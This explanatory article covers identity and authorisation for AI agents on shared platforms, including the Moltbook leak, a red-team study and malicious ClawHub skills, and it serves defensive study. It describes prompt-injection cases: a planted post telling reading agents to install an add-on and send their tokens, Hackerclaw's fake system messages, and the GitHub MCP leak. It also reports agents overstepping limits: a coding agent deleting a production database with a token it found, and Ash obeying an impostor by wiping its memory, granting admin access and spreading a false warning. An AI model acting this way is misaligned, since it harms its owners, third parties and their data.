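# Verified identity for AI agents on shared platforms

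## What it means for an agent to have its own identity

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as posting, buying or calling other software, often without a person approving each step. Agent identity is how a website, shop or company system recognises an agent, finds out who is responsible for it and decides what it may do. People identify themselves with accounts and passwords, and developers register keys for ordinary programs. Neither method suits agents well because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, an agent picks its actions while it runs, from inputs its developer never saw, and can pass work on to other agents. The problem is hardest on platforms that many unrelated parties share. An employer chooses the agents on its own network, but a marketplace or social network has to deal with agents it didn't choose. Such a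 platform must decide whether to accept each agent, and identity engineers call it the relying party.

### One order, three ways in

Suppose the office manager of a small design firm tells an agent to buy twelve chairs from an online marketplace. The agent compares chairs, fills the basket and pays. How the agent accessed the site determines what the marketplace can know about the order.

If the agent uses the manager's login, the marketplace sees her account, her delivery address and her card. In technical terms this is impersonation, which means the agent acts under another party's identity and the platform cannot tell the two apart. Very little else shows that an agent is acting. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, note that many browsing agents run in an ordinary browser, send the same generic description of it as a person's computer would, and sometimes connect from a home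 internet address. They built a dummy website and had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and take part in a forum discussion. Commercial bot detection from Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, caught one of the seven agents. A classifier trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movement caught all seven, partly because some agents paste text instead of typing it and jump to a button without moving the pointer across the page.

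Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, got a similar result with six agent products, which they told apart from people and from one another with 100 per cent accuracy on their own test site. This method is useful for spotting agents, but it identifies only the product, not who sent the agent. It may also stop working, since Wang and colleagues expect that future agents may behave more like people.

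If the firm uses a shared key instead, its purchasing software connects through the marketplace's interface for programs, and every agent in the firm presents the same key. The marketplace can then tell that it is dealing with software, but it cannot tell the chair-buying agent from the one that reorders toner. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) add in *IDs for AI Systems* that such keys usually point to a user or a device and do not let anyone recognise the same agent at a second service. Putting the agent's name in the request helps little, because any attacker can copy the name. Saucier argues in *First-Class Identity for Digital Actors* that a login gives an agent too much access, since it opens the whole human account, and still doesn't let anyone recognise the agent as itself, while a key gives it access but no identity.

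In the third arrangement, the agent presents its own identifier, and the marketplace can verify that it is linked to the firm. An identifier with a verified link to an owner is an owner-mapped identity. Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026) recommends that the resulting record take the form "agent X, acting on behalf of user Y, with delegated authority Z". Through delegation, the manager grants the agent limited authority, and both stay visible. The marketplace can then set rules specific to agents, and might let them ask for quotes freely but require a person to confirm any order above a certain sum. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains common login standards, reports that agents often still act indistinguishably from their users and recommends replacing impersonation with delegation.

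### Owner, user and provider

Three parties are behind the chair order. The office manager is the user, the person the agent is acting for in this task. The design firm is the owner, which is accountable for the agent whether or not it requested this particular purchase. The software company that builds or runs the agent is the provider.

An agent's owner, user and provider are easy to confuse because in small cases one person can be all three. A programmer who writes an agent, runs it on a laptop and sends it to buy a train ticket is one example. With an airline's rebooking agent, the passenger is the user, the airline is the owner, and an outside supplier may be the provider. Consumer assistants are harder to classify. A shopper who subscribes to one is its user, but either the shopper or the subscription company might be responsible for a wrong order. A platform would want that settled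 before the order arrives.

Large organisations need even finer distinctions. Saucier describes a procurement agent that a company controls, one department operates, and another department or a client benefits from. A supplier's marketplace may only need to verify that the agent can request quotes, while the finance system has to approve payment separately. If the record reads only "the user authorized the app", nobody can reconstruct these roles and permissions later. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, also say that the employee, the managers who review the agent's work and the corporation could each bear part of the responsibility. Naming an owner therefore establishes whom to approach first, but a court may still divide the blame.

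Ownership also outlasts any one task. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes an agent's tie to the human responsible for it from delegation, which gives the agent a right to act for a limited time. The manager's permission to buy chairs lapses when the chairs arrive, but the firm still owns the agent.

### Who is this, what may it do, and who answers for it

Authentication establishes who is acting, authorisation determines what that party may do, and accountability means that somebody answers for the result. A concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists authentication, authorisation and auditing as separate problems, each with its own open questions. South adds that when an agent acts for a person, the service has to authenticate both the software's identity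 and that particular person's agreement to give it particular powers.

Verifying an agent's credentials does not ensure that its permissions are appropriate. In April 2026 a coding agent called Cursor was doing routine work in a test environment for PocketOS, a platform for car rental companies. According to Auth0's account, the agent hit a problem with its credentials, found another token with enough permissions and used it to delete the company's entire production database and every volume-level backup in nine seconds, despite instructions to do nothing destructive without approval. The token was genuine, so the server had no technical reason to refuse, but it gave the agent far more authority than anyone had meant it to use. Auth0, which sells identity software, reads the episode as an identity failure. That reading is fair but incomplete, because a backup that the token couldn't reach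 would also have saved the data.

Authorisation without accountability is more familiar. Anyone can open a marketplace account under an invented name, add a prepaid card and have full permission to buy. Chan, Wei and colleagues observe that some services can trace an action only to a pseudonymous internet user. When authentication fails, the wrong party can also be held accountable. If a thief copies the design firm's key and orders forty televisions, the order will be traced to the firm. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a similar attack, "instance spoofing", in which an attacker attaches somebody else's genuine ID to their own agent.

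The marketplace cannot tell from any of the three whether the agent is good at buying chairs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats reliability as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### Credentials, and what a thief can do with them

A credential is a key, token or certificate that a party presents to prove an identity or a permission. The simplest kind is the bearer token, a string of characters that works for anyone who has a copy. The key that a firm's agents share is usually a bearer token, and so is the cookie that keeps a person logged in to an online shop. Anyone who finds one in a log or a configuration file can use it from anywhere.

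Proof of possession prevents a thief from using a copied token without the agent's private key. The agent never sends this key to anyone, but it has a matching public key that anyone may use to check its signatures. Under *RFC 9449*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, the issuer ties each token to a public key, and the agent must prove that it holds the matching private key when it uses the token. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a related scheme in which the agent signs every request, and the signature covers the web address, the time and a number that the agent never reuses. The protection ends if the thief also gets the private key or takes over the machine that holds it.

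Many credentials expire automatically, and revoking one means cancelling it before then. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* contrasts credentials that last minutes and renew automatically with the usual practice for automated programs, which is to embed a long-lived credential in a configuration file and never review it. The scope of a revocation matters as much as its speed. If the chair-buying agent uses the firm's shared key, cancelling the key also stops the toner agent, and if it uses the manager's login, locking the account locks her out too. Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* lists the ability to suspend an agent without disrupting its users among the properties that existing arrangements lack.

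A verifiable credential is a digitally signed statement about its holder that a third party can check. For example, a bank might sign a statement that an agent belongs to a design firm, and a marketplace could check the signature even if it had never dealt with the firm.

All of this guards against somebody else using the agent's credentials, but prompt injection gets the agent itself to misuse them. An injection is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A dishonest seller could hide a line in a chair's description telling any agent that reads it to add a five-year warranty and send the buyer's order history to an outside address. The agent has to read descriptions to do its work, and its model receives both the manager's request and the seller's text as words. Booth and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the attacker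 addresses the agent, from indirect injection, where the attacker leaves the text in material that the agent will come across.

Security researchers demonstrated the indirect kind in May 2025 on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. As Kalyanasundaram recounts, they planted instructions in a public issue, a type of post used to report bugs. An AI assistant connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to outside tools and data, read the issue and leaked data from its user's private repositories. The requests came from the real agent, so the attack required no stolen credential, and proof of possession would not have prevented it. Kalyanasundaram blames the lack of an identity and permission boundary around the agent and argues that narrow, single-purpose tokens would have limited the attack. The lack of a permission boundary mattered more, because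 an agent with its own identity and the same wide access would have leaked the same files, although the log would have identified it correctly.

### Which thing has the identity

"The agent" can refer to several things at once, and Otsuka and colleagues warn that running them together leads to mismatched solutions. Applied to the chair order, their levels look like this:

| Level | What it picks out | In the chair order | What ends or changes it |
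|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained AI model | The language model underneath, which many other firms' agents also use | Retraining |
| Configured agent | One set-up of instructions, tools and credentials | The firm's purchasing agent | A new instruction, tool or credential |
| Running process | One execution on one machine | The process that placed this order | The end of the task |
| Delegated grant | Authority that somebody handed over | The manager's permission to spend a set sum on chairs | Expiry or withdrawal |

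The delegated grant differs from the others, as Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge, because a model, a configured agent or a process can each hold one. Because identity has several levels, a correct answer about one level may not answer the question being asked. For example, a certificate for the running process proves that a trusted program is connected, but not who it is buying for. The laboratory studies of mouse movement identify a product, which is a broader category than a single firm's configured agent.

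These distinctions hardly arise with people, because a person has one body, which persists through sleep and changes of job. Passports and fingerprints rely on that. An agent has nothing comparable, since its owner can repeatedly copy the model, the set-up and even the key, and no cryptographic test will tell the copies apart. The design firm could run fifty purchasing agents on Monday and none on Tuesday. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) adds that several agents may share one device and one agent may work across many. For this reason, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for a separate identifier for each instance, so that investigators can tell which of several identical copies did what. However, some agents exist for only one short task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, notes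 that lasting credentials are unworkable for these agents, which need short-lived ones instead.

Reconfiguration causes the opposite problem, in which one identifier covers two different things. If the firm rewrites the agent's instructions or swaps in another model, an agent with a good record at the marketplace can then behave differently under the same name. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to include a digital fingerprint of the model and software version in the identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the document. Under that rule, an agent would lose its history with every routine update. A looser rule would preserve the history but let the changed agent keep a reputation it had not earned. Booth and colleagues leave open whether the information attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or should change with the task.

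The owner stays the same when an agent is copied or rewritten. Because agents are not legal persons, Chan, Wei and colleagues define identity binding as authenticating a human or corporation, then linking that party to the agent or its actions. A platform may still be able to tell that it is dealing with the same firm as last week, even if it cannot tell whether the agent is the same.

### Five questions for any platform

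The Singapore report lists three functions of agent identifiers: letting others verify whom they are dealing with, attributing actions afterwards, and supporting intervention when something goes wrong. The answers to five questions show how fully a platform supports these functions.

1. *Can the platform tell the agent from its user?* Under the manager's login it can only guess from the way the pointer moves. A firm yes requires a signal that the agent presents openly and the platform can check.

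2. *Does the identifier lead to a verified owner?* Somebody has to have checked the link, against a company register or a bank's records for instance. A platform can label an account "agent" and still have no idea who runs it.

3. *Who can see that owner?* Chan, Wei and colleagues compare identity binding to car licence plates and registries, and stress that linking an owner to an agent need not make the owner public. The name might be open to everyone, to the platform alone, or only to an authority that releases it for legal action. Secrecy protects the owner's privacy, but it can also hide from a platform that ten troublesome agents belong to one person.

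4. *Is the credential useless to a thief?* A bearer token is not. A short expiry time shrinks the thief's opportunity from months to minutes, and proof of possession removes it for as long as the private key stays private.

5. *Can one agent be cut off without cutting off its user?* If the chair-buying agent has its own identifier, the marketplace can block it and the manager can log in and finish the order herself. The block achieves little, though, if the owner can register a replacement a minute later under a new name, so a useful yes here depends on a verified owner as well.

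## Moltbook: a social network that could not say who its agents were

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in the last week of January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with topic boards, threaded comments, votes and a score called karma. According to its home page, humans were welcome to observe. Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr created it for users of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can run on a person's own computer, answer email, run code and browse the web.

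Unlike the marketplace in the chair example, Moltbook gave every agent its own name and key, and it asked the owner to vouch for the agent from an account on X (formerly Twitter). This is close to an owner-mapped identity. But within a week, security researchers discovered that anyone on the internet could read every agent's key, and that the 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 owners.

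### How an agent joined

In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the site's home page as it looked on 30 January. The page listed three steps for enrolling an agent: the owner sends the agent the address of an instruction file, the agent signs up and returns a claim link, and the owner posts on X to verify ownership.

The agent did most of the setup itself. It read the file, saved Moltbook's instructions alongside its own and registered through the site's API. Moltbook then generated an API key, which is a bearer token. According to *Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026), this key allowed the agent to begin posting.

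*Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, shows that each agent's record also held a claim token, for claiming ownership, and a short verification code, for use during registration. Presumably, the claim link contained the token, and the code matched the owner's post on X to the right agent. The agent's profile showed the owner's X handle publicly, but the owner's email address was meant to stay private.

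Moltbook learned fairly little about the owner from this check, which established only that somebody controlled a particular X account. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) cites the site's privacy policy, under which a login through X supplied a username, a profile picture, an email address and a display name, which anyone can make up.

Moltbook also did not limit how often anyone could register. Wiz found that a short program could create millions of agents, and that a person could post as an "agent" by sending an ordinary web request. Willison's copy of the home page shows 32,912 agents. By the following evening, when Wiz contacted the site, it was advertising 1.5 million.

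The instruction file also had the agent fetch another file from Moltbook every four hours or so and follow the instructions in it. Willison pointed out that this was safe only as long as the site's owner stayed honest and nobody broke into it.

### What Wiz found in the database

Moltbook's founder had announced on X that AI had built the site and that he hadn't written a line of its code. Wiz's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every browser.

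Moltbook's mistake was failing to restrict what that key could access, not publishing it. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database hosting service that designs some of its keys for public use, to identify a project. Row-level security protects the data through database rules that determine which rows a request may read or change. If Moltbook had set such rules, a stranger using the public key would have received an error or an empty list. It hadn't, so the key gave every visitor an administrator's powers.

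The researchers tested this by requesting a few rows from the table of agents, and the database returned the API keys of the site's most popular agents. They then asked for tables that didn't exist, because the error messages suggested the names of tables that did. In this way they mapped about 4.75 million exposed records, including:

- about 1.5 million agent tokens, with the claim tokens and verification codes beside them
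- the details of some 17,000 owners, including email addresses and X handles
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained OpenAI keys in plain text
- another 29,631 email addresses, from people who had signed up for a planned product for developers.

There was an average of 88 agents per owner, but a few people running registration programs could have created most of them, and the typical owner could have had only one. Either way, the advertised total of 1.5 million agents did not indicate how many people were taking part.

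A thief could have used the OpenAI keys to run up charges at OpenAI without returning to Moltbook, and fixing the site would not have cancelled the keys.

Wiz reported the problem at once, and the security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the same fault independently. The repair took several rounds:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer through X |
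| 22:06 | Wiz reports the missing access rules |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz discovers that it can still change any post |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks write access |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, including the developer sign-ups and one named for identity verifications |
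| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining tables |

For 75 minutes after the first fix, strangers could no longer read the agents' keys but could still rewrite what the agents had posted. Wiz demonstrated this by replacing the text of a live post with a harmless test notice. Such tampering was more dangerous on Moltbook than on an ordinary forum because many of the readers were programs that might act on the new text.

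Closing the tables also did not cancel keys that somebody might already have copied, so Moltbook had to reset them. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that the site went offline for about 44 hours and returned on 3 February with every agent's token reset, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. This was a crude form of revocation, since it cut off every agent to stop an unknown number of thieves. About three quarters of the agents that Li had classed as autonomous disappeared from the data, although some of their owners had probably just lost interest.

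### One leaked token, followed to its readers

Tidybot, an agent invented for this example, posts tips on organising files and has a large following. Its owner is a schoolteacher whose X handle appears on its profile. On the evening of 31 January, before the first fix, an attacker selects it as a target.

1. *Theft.* The attacker uses the public database key to read the table of agents and copies Tidybot's token.
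2. *Impersonation.* The attacker submits a new post with that token. Moltbook recognises the token and publishes the post under Tidybot's name, next to its karma and the teacher's handle.
3. *Planted text.* The post recommends an add-on that sorts downloads. It also tells any agent reading it to install the add-on and reply in a private message with its own Moltbook token, supposedly to activate the software.
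4. *Readers.* Over the next few hours, other agents make their regular visit and read the post. Suppose that two of them obey. The attacker now has two more tokens, and software running on two more computers, and can repeat the process under new names.

Wiz carried out the first step and concluded that the second would have worked for every account on the site. Kirk warned that a hijacker could use a popular agent to promote cryptocurrency fraud. Neither reported an attack carried out from start to finish.

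Proof of possession would have stopped the attacker at the second step, because Moltbook's table would have held only Tidybot's public key, which can't be used to post. But until 00:44 anyone could rewrite an existing post without a token, so the attacker could still have put the same text into Tidybot's most popular post. Readers could have detected this only if Tidybot had signed the post itself and they had checked the signature against a public key stored where the attacker couldn't change it. Proof of possession would also have made the tokens collected in the fourth step useless, but it would not have protected an agent whose computer was running the attacker's add-on.

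Tidybot's owner link would not have prevented the impersonation, but suspicious readers could have used it to contact the teacher, who could have disowned the post. The link would have been more useful against an attacker who registered a new agent instead of stealing one, since Moltbook could then have banned the owner along with the agent, although a banned owner could easily get another X account. The leak may also have put owner links at risk, because it included the claim tokens. If the teacher hadn't yet claimed Tidybot, a thief could presumably have claimed it first.

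Rate limits would have let the planted post through, since a single post from a trusted account was enough. They would have slowed the next stage, when captured agents started posting copies. But a limit on each token does little to stop someone who has 1.5 million tokens and can post once from each. A limit on each owner would be harder to evade by registering new agents, but it only works if the site knows which agents share an owner.

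None of these measures changes what an agent does with the text it reads, and a verified sender can still pass on a hostile instruction. In the fourth step, the best protection would have been to deny the reading agent permission to install software or reveal its token.

### The database fault and the identity fault

Wiz correctly traced the database exposure to a single configuration setting. Even if Moltbook had checked every owner's passport, the missing access rules would still have let strangers read the private messages and rewrite the posts. The leak might have been worse, since it could have included passport details.

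Securing every database table did not fix the separate identity problem. A person could still post as an agent, and one owner could still run hundreds of agents. Kirk calls the database error a side issue and is more concerned about the long-lived keys and broad access that people give their agents. He recommends short-lived tokens that an intermediary issues on behalf of a real user, with a record of every grant and action. It is not surprising that Kirk and Wiz emphasize different problems, since Kirk works for Okta, which sells identity software, and Wiz sells tools for finding misconfigured systems.

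Short-lived tokens would have given little protection while the table was open, because a thief could have gone back and copied the new ones. They would have helped afterwards. If tokens had lasted ten minutes, any copied before the first fix would have expired by 23:39, but the actual tokens remained usable until Moltbook went offline and reset them.

In early February Moltbook introduced a reverse CAPTCHA, a test that agents had to pass to post. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a study that ran its own agents on the site, describes a later version as an arithmetic problem written in words with stray symbols added. Agents had five minutes to answer and were suspended after ten failures. Passing showed that a program able to solve the problem was probably involved, but not who owned it or who had written the post. A person could have a chatbot solve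 the problem and then post whatever they liked.

Moltbook also wrongly suspended an agent called eudaemon_0 for failing the test, although few accounts looked more like a machine. It was among the site's most active agents, and *Autoreflection* (2026) counted 6,224 comments from it over eleven days, nearly a fifth of them less than a second after the one before. Moltbook then reinstated it with verified status. The paper also notes that the test conflicts with a security design eudaemon_0 had described, in which an agent's safeguards would stop it from answering a challenge delivered through the site's content. An agent may therefore be more likely to fail the more carefully its owner protects it from hostile text.

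Researchers had to infer from timing which posts came from autonomous agents. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, so Li measured how regularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the mean gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores zero. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent fell in the first group and 54.8 per cent in the second. None of the six viral episodes Li examined, which included agents apparently founding a religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

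Li used the February reset to check the method. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, far more than their usual share, as one would expect if people were closely involved in running them. This is decent evidence, but it doesn't show who wrote any particular post. Someone who watches the site closely could reconnect an agent quickly without dictating its words. The method would also classify an account as autonomous if a person scheduled a script to publish their own text every four hours.

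### Scams and planted instructions

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), the most detailed survey of hostile material on the site, covers its first seventeen days. 10a Labs used a language model to sort 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts, and its staff checked a sample of about 400. It found that 18.28 per cent of posts were toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were classed as manipulative, a category 10a Labs concedes may be too broad. The figure for explicitly malicious posts, 3,378 or 1.48 per cent of the total, is firmer because a security specialist reviewed them by hand.

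Some of these posts were direct requests for agents' secret keys. Others offered free access to a commercial AI model through an unfamiliar server, whose operator could have read everything the agent sent and altered the replies. One advertised a single command for connecting to a "hospital" project, which would have run unknown code on the owner's computer. These posts appeared in ordinary discussions of trading and automation, so agents could come across them during normal use. Li cites a separate count by the Simula Research Laboratory, which found injected instructions in 2.6 per cent of content.

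Much of the activity came from very few accounts. On 31 January, a few hours before Wiz made contact, an account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 near-identical posts in one minute. Hackerclaw and a second account, thehackerman, then published 1,884 posts containing a prompt injection. Each imitated a hidden system message and included fake calls to the site meant to make agents upvote and follow. Even a generous rate limit would have stopped the flood. 10a Labs inferred from the accounts' behaviour that one person probably ran both. A working owner link would have shown Moltbook whether they had the same owner.

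Li found a similar concentration among comments, with four accounts producing 32 per cent of them. After Moltbook intervened, this bot farming fell to 0.5 per cent of activity, so the site could deal with heavy abusers once it had noticed them. Two accounts published the largest group of malicious posts, which advertised a trading scam, but 112 accounts posted links to cryptocurrency scams. Blocking an owner works well when a few accounts are responsible for the abuse. When many accounts are involved, it helps only if a small number of people control most of them.

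All of these figures measure exposure. 10a Labs did not try to measure how many agents obeyed a planted instruction, which would be the most useful figure to have.

### Meta's purchase and the registry

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). It did not disclose the price. Schlicht and Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research unit. In a public statement quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, Meta praised the founders' "always-on directory" for connecting agents.

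In an internal post, Meta vice president Vishal Shah went further, claiming that the team had established "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". Axios obtained the post, and TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* quotes it.

Some evidence supports the claim about owners. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) collected data on 46,872 agents from the site's first twelve days and found owner information on every profile. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) used the X accounts on agents' profiles, sometimes with other public contact details, to find the owners, and interviewed 11 of them.

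Other accounts are less favourable. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human as optional. At the time of the sale Moltbook claimed 2.8 million agents, but according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’*, owners had verified just under 200,000 of them on X, or about 7 per cent. These reports may be compatible, since most registered agents had apparently never written anything. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found only 175,036 that had posted or commented by 29 March. If the verified agents were largely the active ones, the registry covered much of the conversation even though it included very little of the advertised membership.

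The word "verified" is harder to defend. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* reports that Moltbook did not enforce or verify the authenticity of its agents, and that outsiders could not tell whether an agent was autonomous or operated by a person. Moltbook therefore fails the first of the five questions, whether the platform can tell the agent from its user, even though agents had separate accounts. On the second, it linked some agents to an owner, but only to the owner's X account. On the third, everyone could see the owner's handle, and the site meant to keep the email address private. On the fourth, a thief could make full use of a stolen token. Moltbook does best on the fifth, because it could suspend one agent without affecting the owner's X account or other agents, although in the early weeks the owner could have registered a replacement immediately.

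Moltbook changed its terms after the sale. DigitalToday reports that the old terms held the AI itself responsible for an agent's posts, which made little sense because an agent can't pay damages or appear in court. The new terms make users fully responsible for what their agents do and set a minimum age of 13. Operators still had to sign up through X, so the new terms didn't give the site a better way to find out who the responsible user was.

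The Decoder reported in March that existing customers could keep using Moltbook temporarily. The site was still running on 15 June, when Lai and colleagues collected data for the third and last time, bringing their count to 181,585 agents. In the October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, Garcia (2026) reports more than 4 million posts, 19 million comments and about 185,000 active agents. The number of active agents has so barely grown since March, although existing agents have kept posting. Meta does not appear to have published a specification for the registry or opened it to other platforms.

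## Messages and add-ons from unverified sources

Moltbook had to work out who was behind each agent. When a stranger writes to an agent or offers it new software, the agent is the relying party and must decide whether the source has any right to direct it. In 2026, researchers tested this decision by posing as an agent's owner. Criminals exploited it on a larger scale through ClawHub, a marketplace where almost anyone could publish instructions for other people's agents.

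### A stranger with the owner's name

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty AI researchers tried to make six working agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the assistant software that Moltbook was built for. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used the model Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent managed an email account and used Discord, a chat service where its owner and other people could message it. It could also run commands on its own virtual machine and edit the files that held its instructions and memory.

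Ash's owner was called Chris. Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, but Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed the trick because the account still had the researcher's user ID. Anyone on Discord can change their display name, but an account's user ID stays the same.

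The researcher next opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". Ash could not see the earlier conversation from there, so its suspicions did not carry over. It accepted the researcher as its owner based only on the display name and the tone of the messages. On the researcher's instructions, it began preparing to shut down. It also deleted the files that held its memory, its tool settings and its records of the people it had dealt with, then took a new name and gave the researcher administrative access.

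Ash therefore had a reliable signal, the user ID, but relied on one that anybody could fake. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's permanent instructions so that the agent can check it in every channel. This would work on Discord, but an owner who also writes by email or through another app would need a different identifier for each.

After the two weeks, Shapira used the same method to start a rumour. Posing as Chris, she told Ash that a man with an invented name was planning violence and ordered it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its whole contact list. It also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, but its account was suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, recipients were asking Shapira about the message. Checking the sender's address would have revealed nothing wrong, because the email did come from Ash.

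The study shows that this attack is possible, but Shapira and colleagues were looking for single failures and did not measure how often it works. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. In another test, an agent refused more than fourteen variations of a trick that used fake system tags to claim special authority.

Some strangers obtained private information without impersonating anyone. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and asked Ash for a list of recent emails. Ash sent him details of 124 messages, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine. Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number but disclosed it when asked for the email that contained it. Recognising the owner is useful only if a rule also limits what everyone else may ask for.

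Doug and Mira did better, although their method had a flaw. A researcher emailed them claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents refused to believe it and asked for confirmation on Discord, where Andy replied that he was himself. They were right, but if the story had been true, the impostor would have given the same answer. They also rejected every other proof the researcher offered, so an owner who had really lost the account could not have regained control by writing to them. A better check would use something an impostor is unlikely to have, such as a key stored on the owner's device.

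This set-up did well on the first of the five questions, since the agents had their own accounts, and on the fifth, since an owner could stop an agent's machine without losing access to Discord. The third hardly mattered because the group's members could find out who owned which agent. The set-up was weakest on the second, because Ash's link to Chris was a statement in its instructions that Ash could not verify and that an impostor could persuade it to rewrite. On the fourth, a thief who stole Chris's Discord login would have passed even a strict check of the user ID.

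### ClawHub and its publishers

A skill is an add-on that gives an agent a new ability, such as summarising videos or checking a calendar. Its main component is a text file, usually named SKILL.md, that explains the task to the agent in ordinary language. The package may also include code. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) notes that a malicious skill can use the agent's privileges to open local files and send their contents elsewhere. The user does not have to grant these privileges again, because the agent already has them.

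ClawHub, the official marketplace for OpenClaw skills, grew from fewer than 3,000 skills at the start of February 2026 to more than 56,000 by July, according to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026). The user may not choose which skill to install. If someone tells the agent to "install skill vetter", the agent searches ClawHub for a match and takes the top result when it is uncertain.

In early February, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub (The Hacker News, 2026). The age requirement slowed down attackers in a hurry but revealed nothing about who they were. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that no skill marketplace tied publications to a verified identity, so ClawHub could not tell a criminal's new account from an honest beginner's.

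### What the audits found

The security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The malicious skills posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, video tools and software updaters, and 29 had names similar to ClawHub's to catch users who mistyped it.

Most of them worked like this:

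1. The user finds a skill with professional-looking documentation.
2. A section headed "Prerequisites" asks for another program to be installed first.
3. On a Mac, the installation command downloads Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. On Windows, the download is a program that records keystrokes.
4. The malware collects saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys (which give access to other computers) and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. On Windows it can also capture keys that the agent uses.

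This kind of fraud is older than skill marketplaces, but a few other skills used the agent more directly. One called rankaj, which posed as a weather tool, read the file that held the agent's keys and sent the contents to an outside address. Two more contained working code for searching a betting market, along with a hidden line that gave the attacker remote control of the computer whenever somebody ran a search.

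Other auditors reported much lower shares. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, judged 49 of 2,556 skills likely to be malicious. Snyk (2026), another security company, announced 1,467 malicious payloads, but *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) reports 76 from the same study of 3,984 skills. The larger number is 37 per cent of the sample, close to the 36 per cent in which Snyk found prompt injection, so it probably includes suspicious skills as well as confirmed attacks.

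| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, start of February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | over 10,700 | 824 | under 8% |
| Snyk, as reported in *Security of OpenClaw Agents* | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |

The auditors used different methods and definitions while ClawHub was changing quickly, so no single figure is reliable. Even at the lowest figure, 1.9 per cent, someone who installed 36 skills at random would have about an even chance of getting at least one malicious skill.

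*Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that by 5 February the security team Antiy CERT had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. A limit of five skills for each new account would have held those twelve accounts to 60 skills, and the attackers would have needed 237 accounts to publish all 1,184. Opening that many accounts is a nuisance when they are free, but it becomes a serious obstacle if each one requires a different verified person or company.

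### How ClawHub changed its checks

ClawHub first responded by adding a button for reporting skills, and it automatically hid any skill that more than three users had reported. OpenClaw also introduced automatic scans by VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. At first the scans ran after publication, and skills marked as suspicious remained available with a warning.

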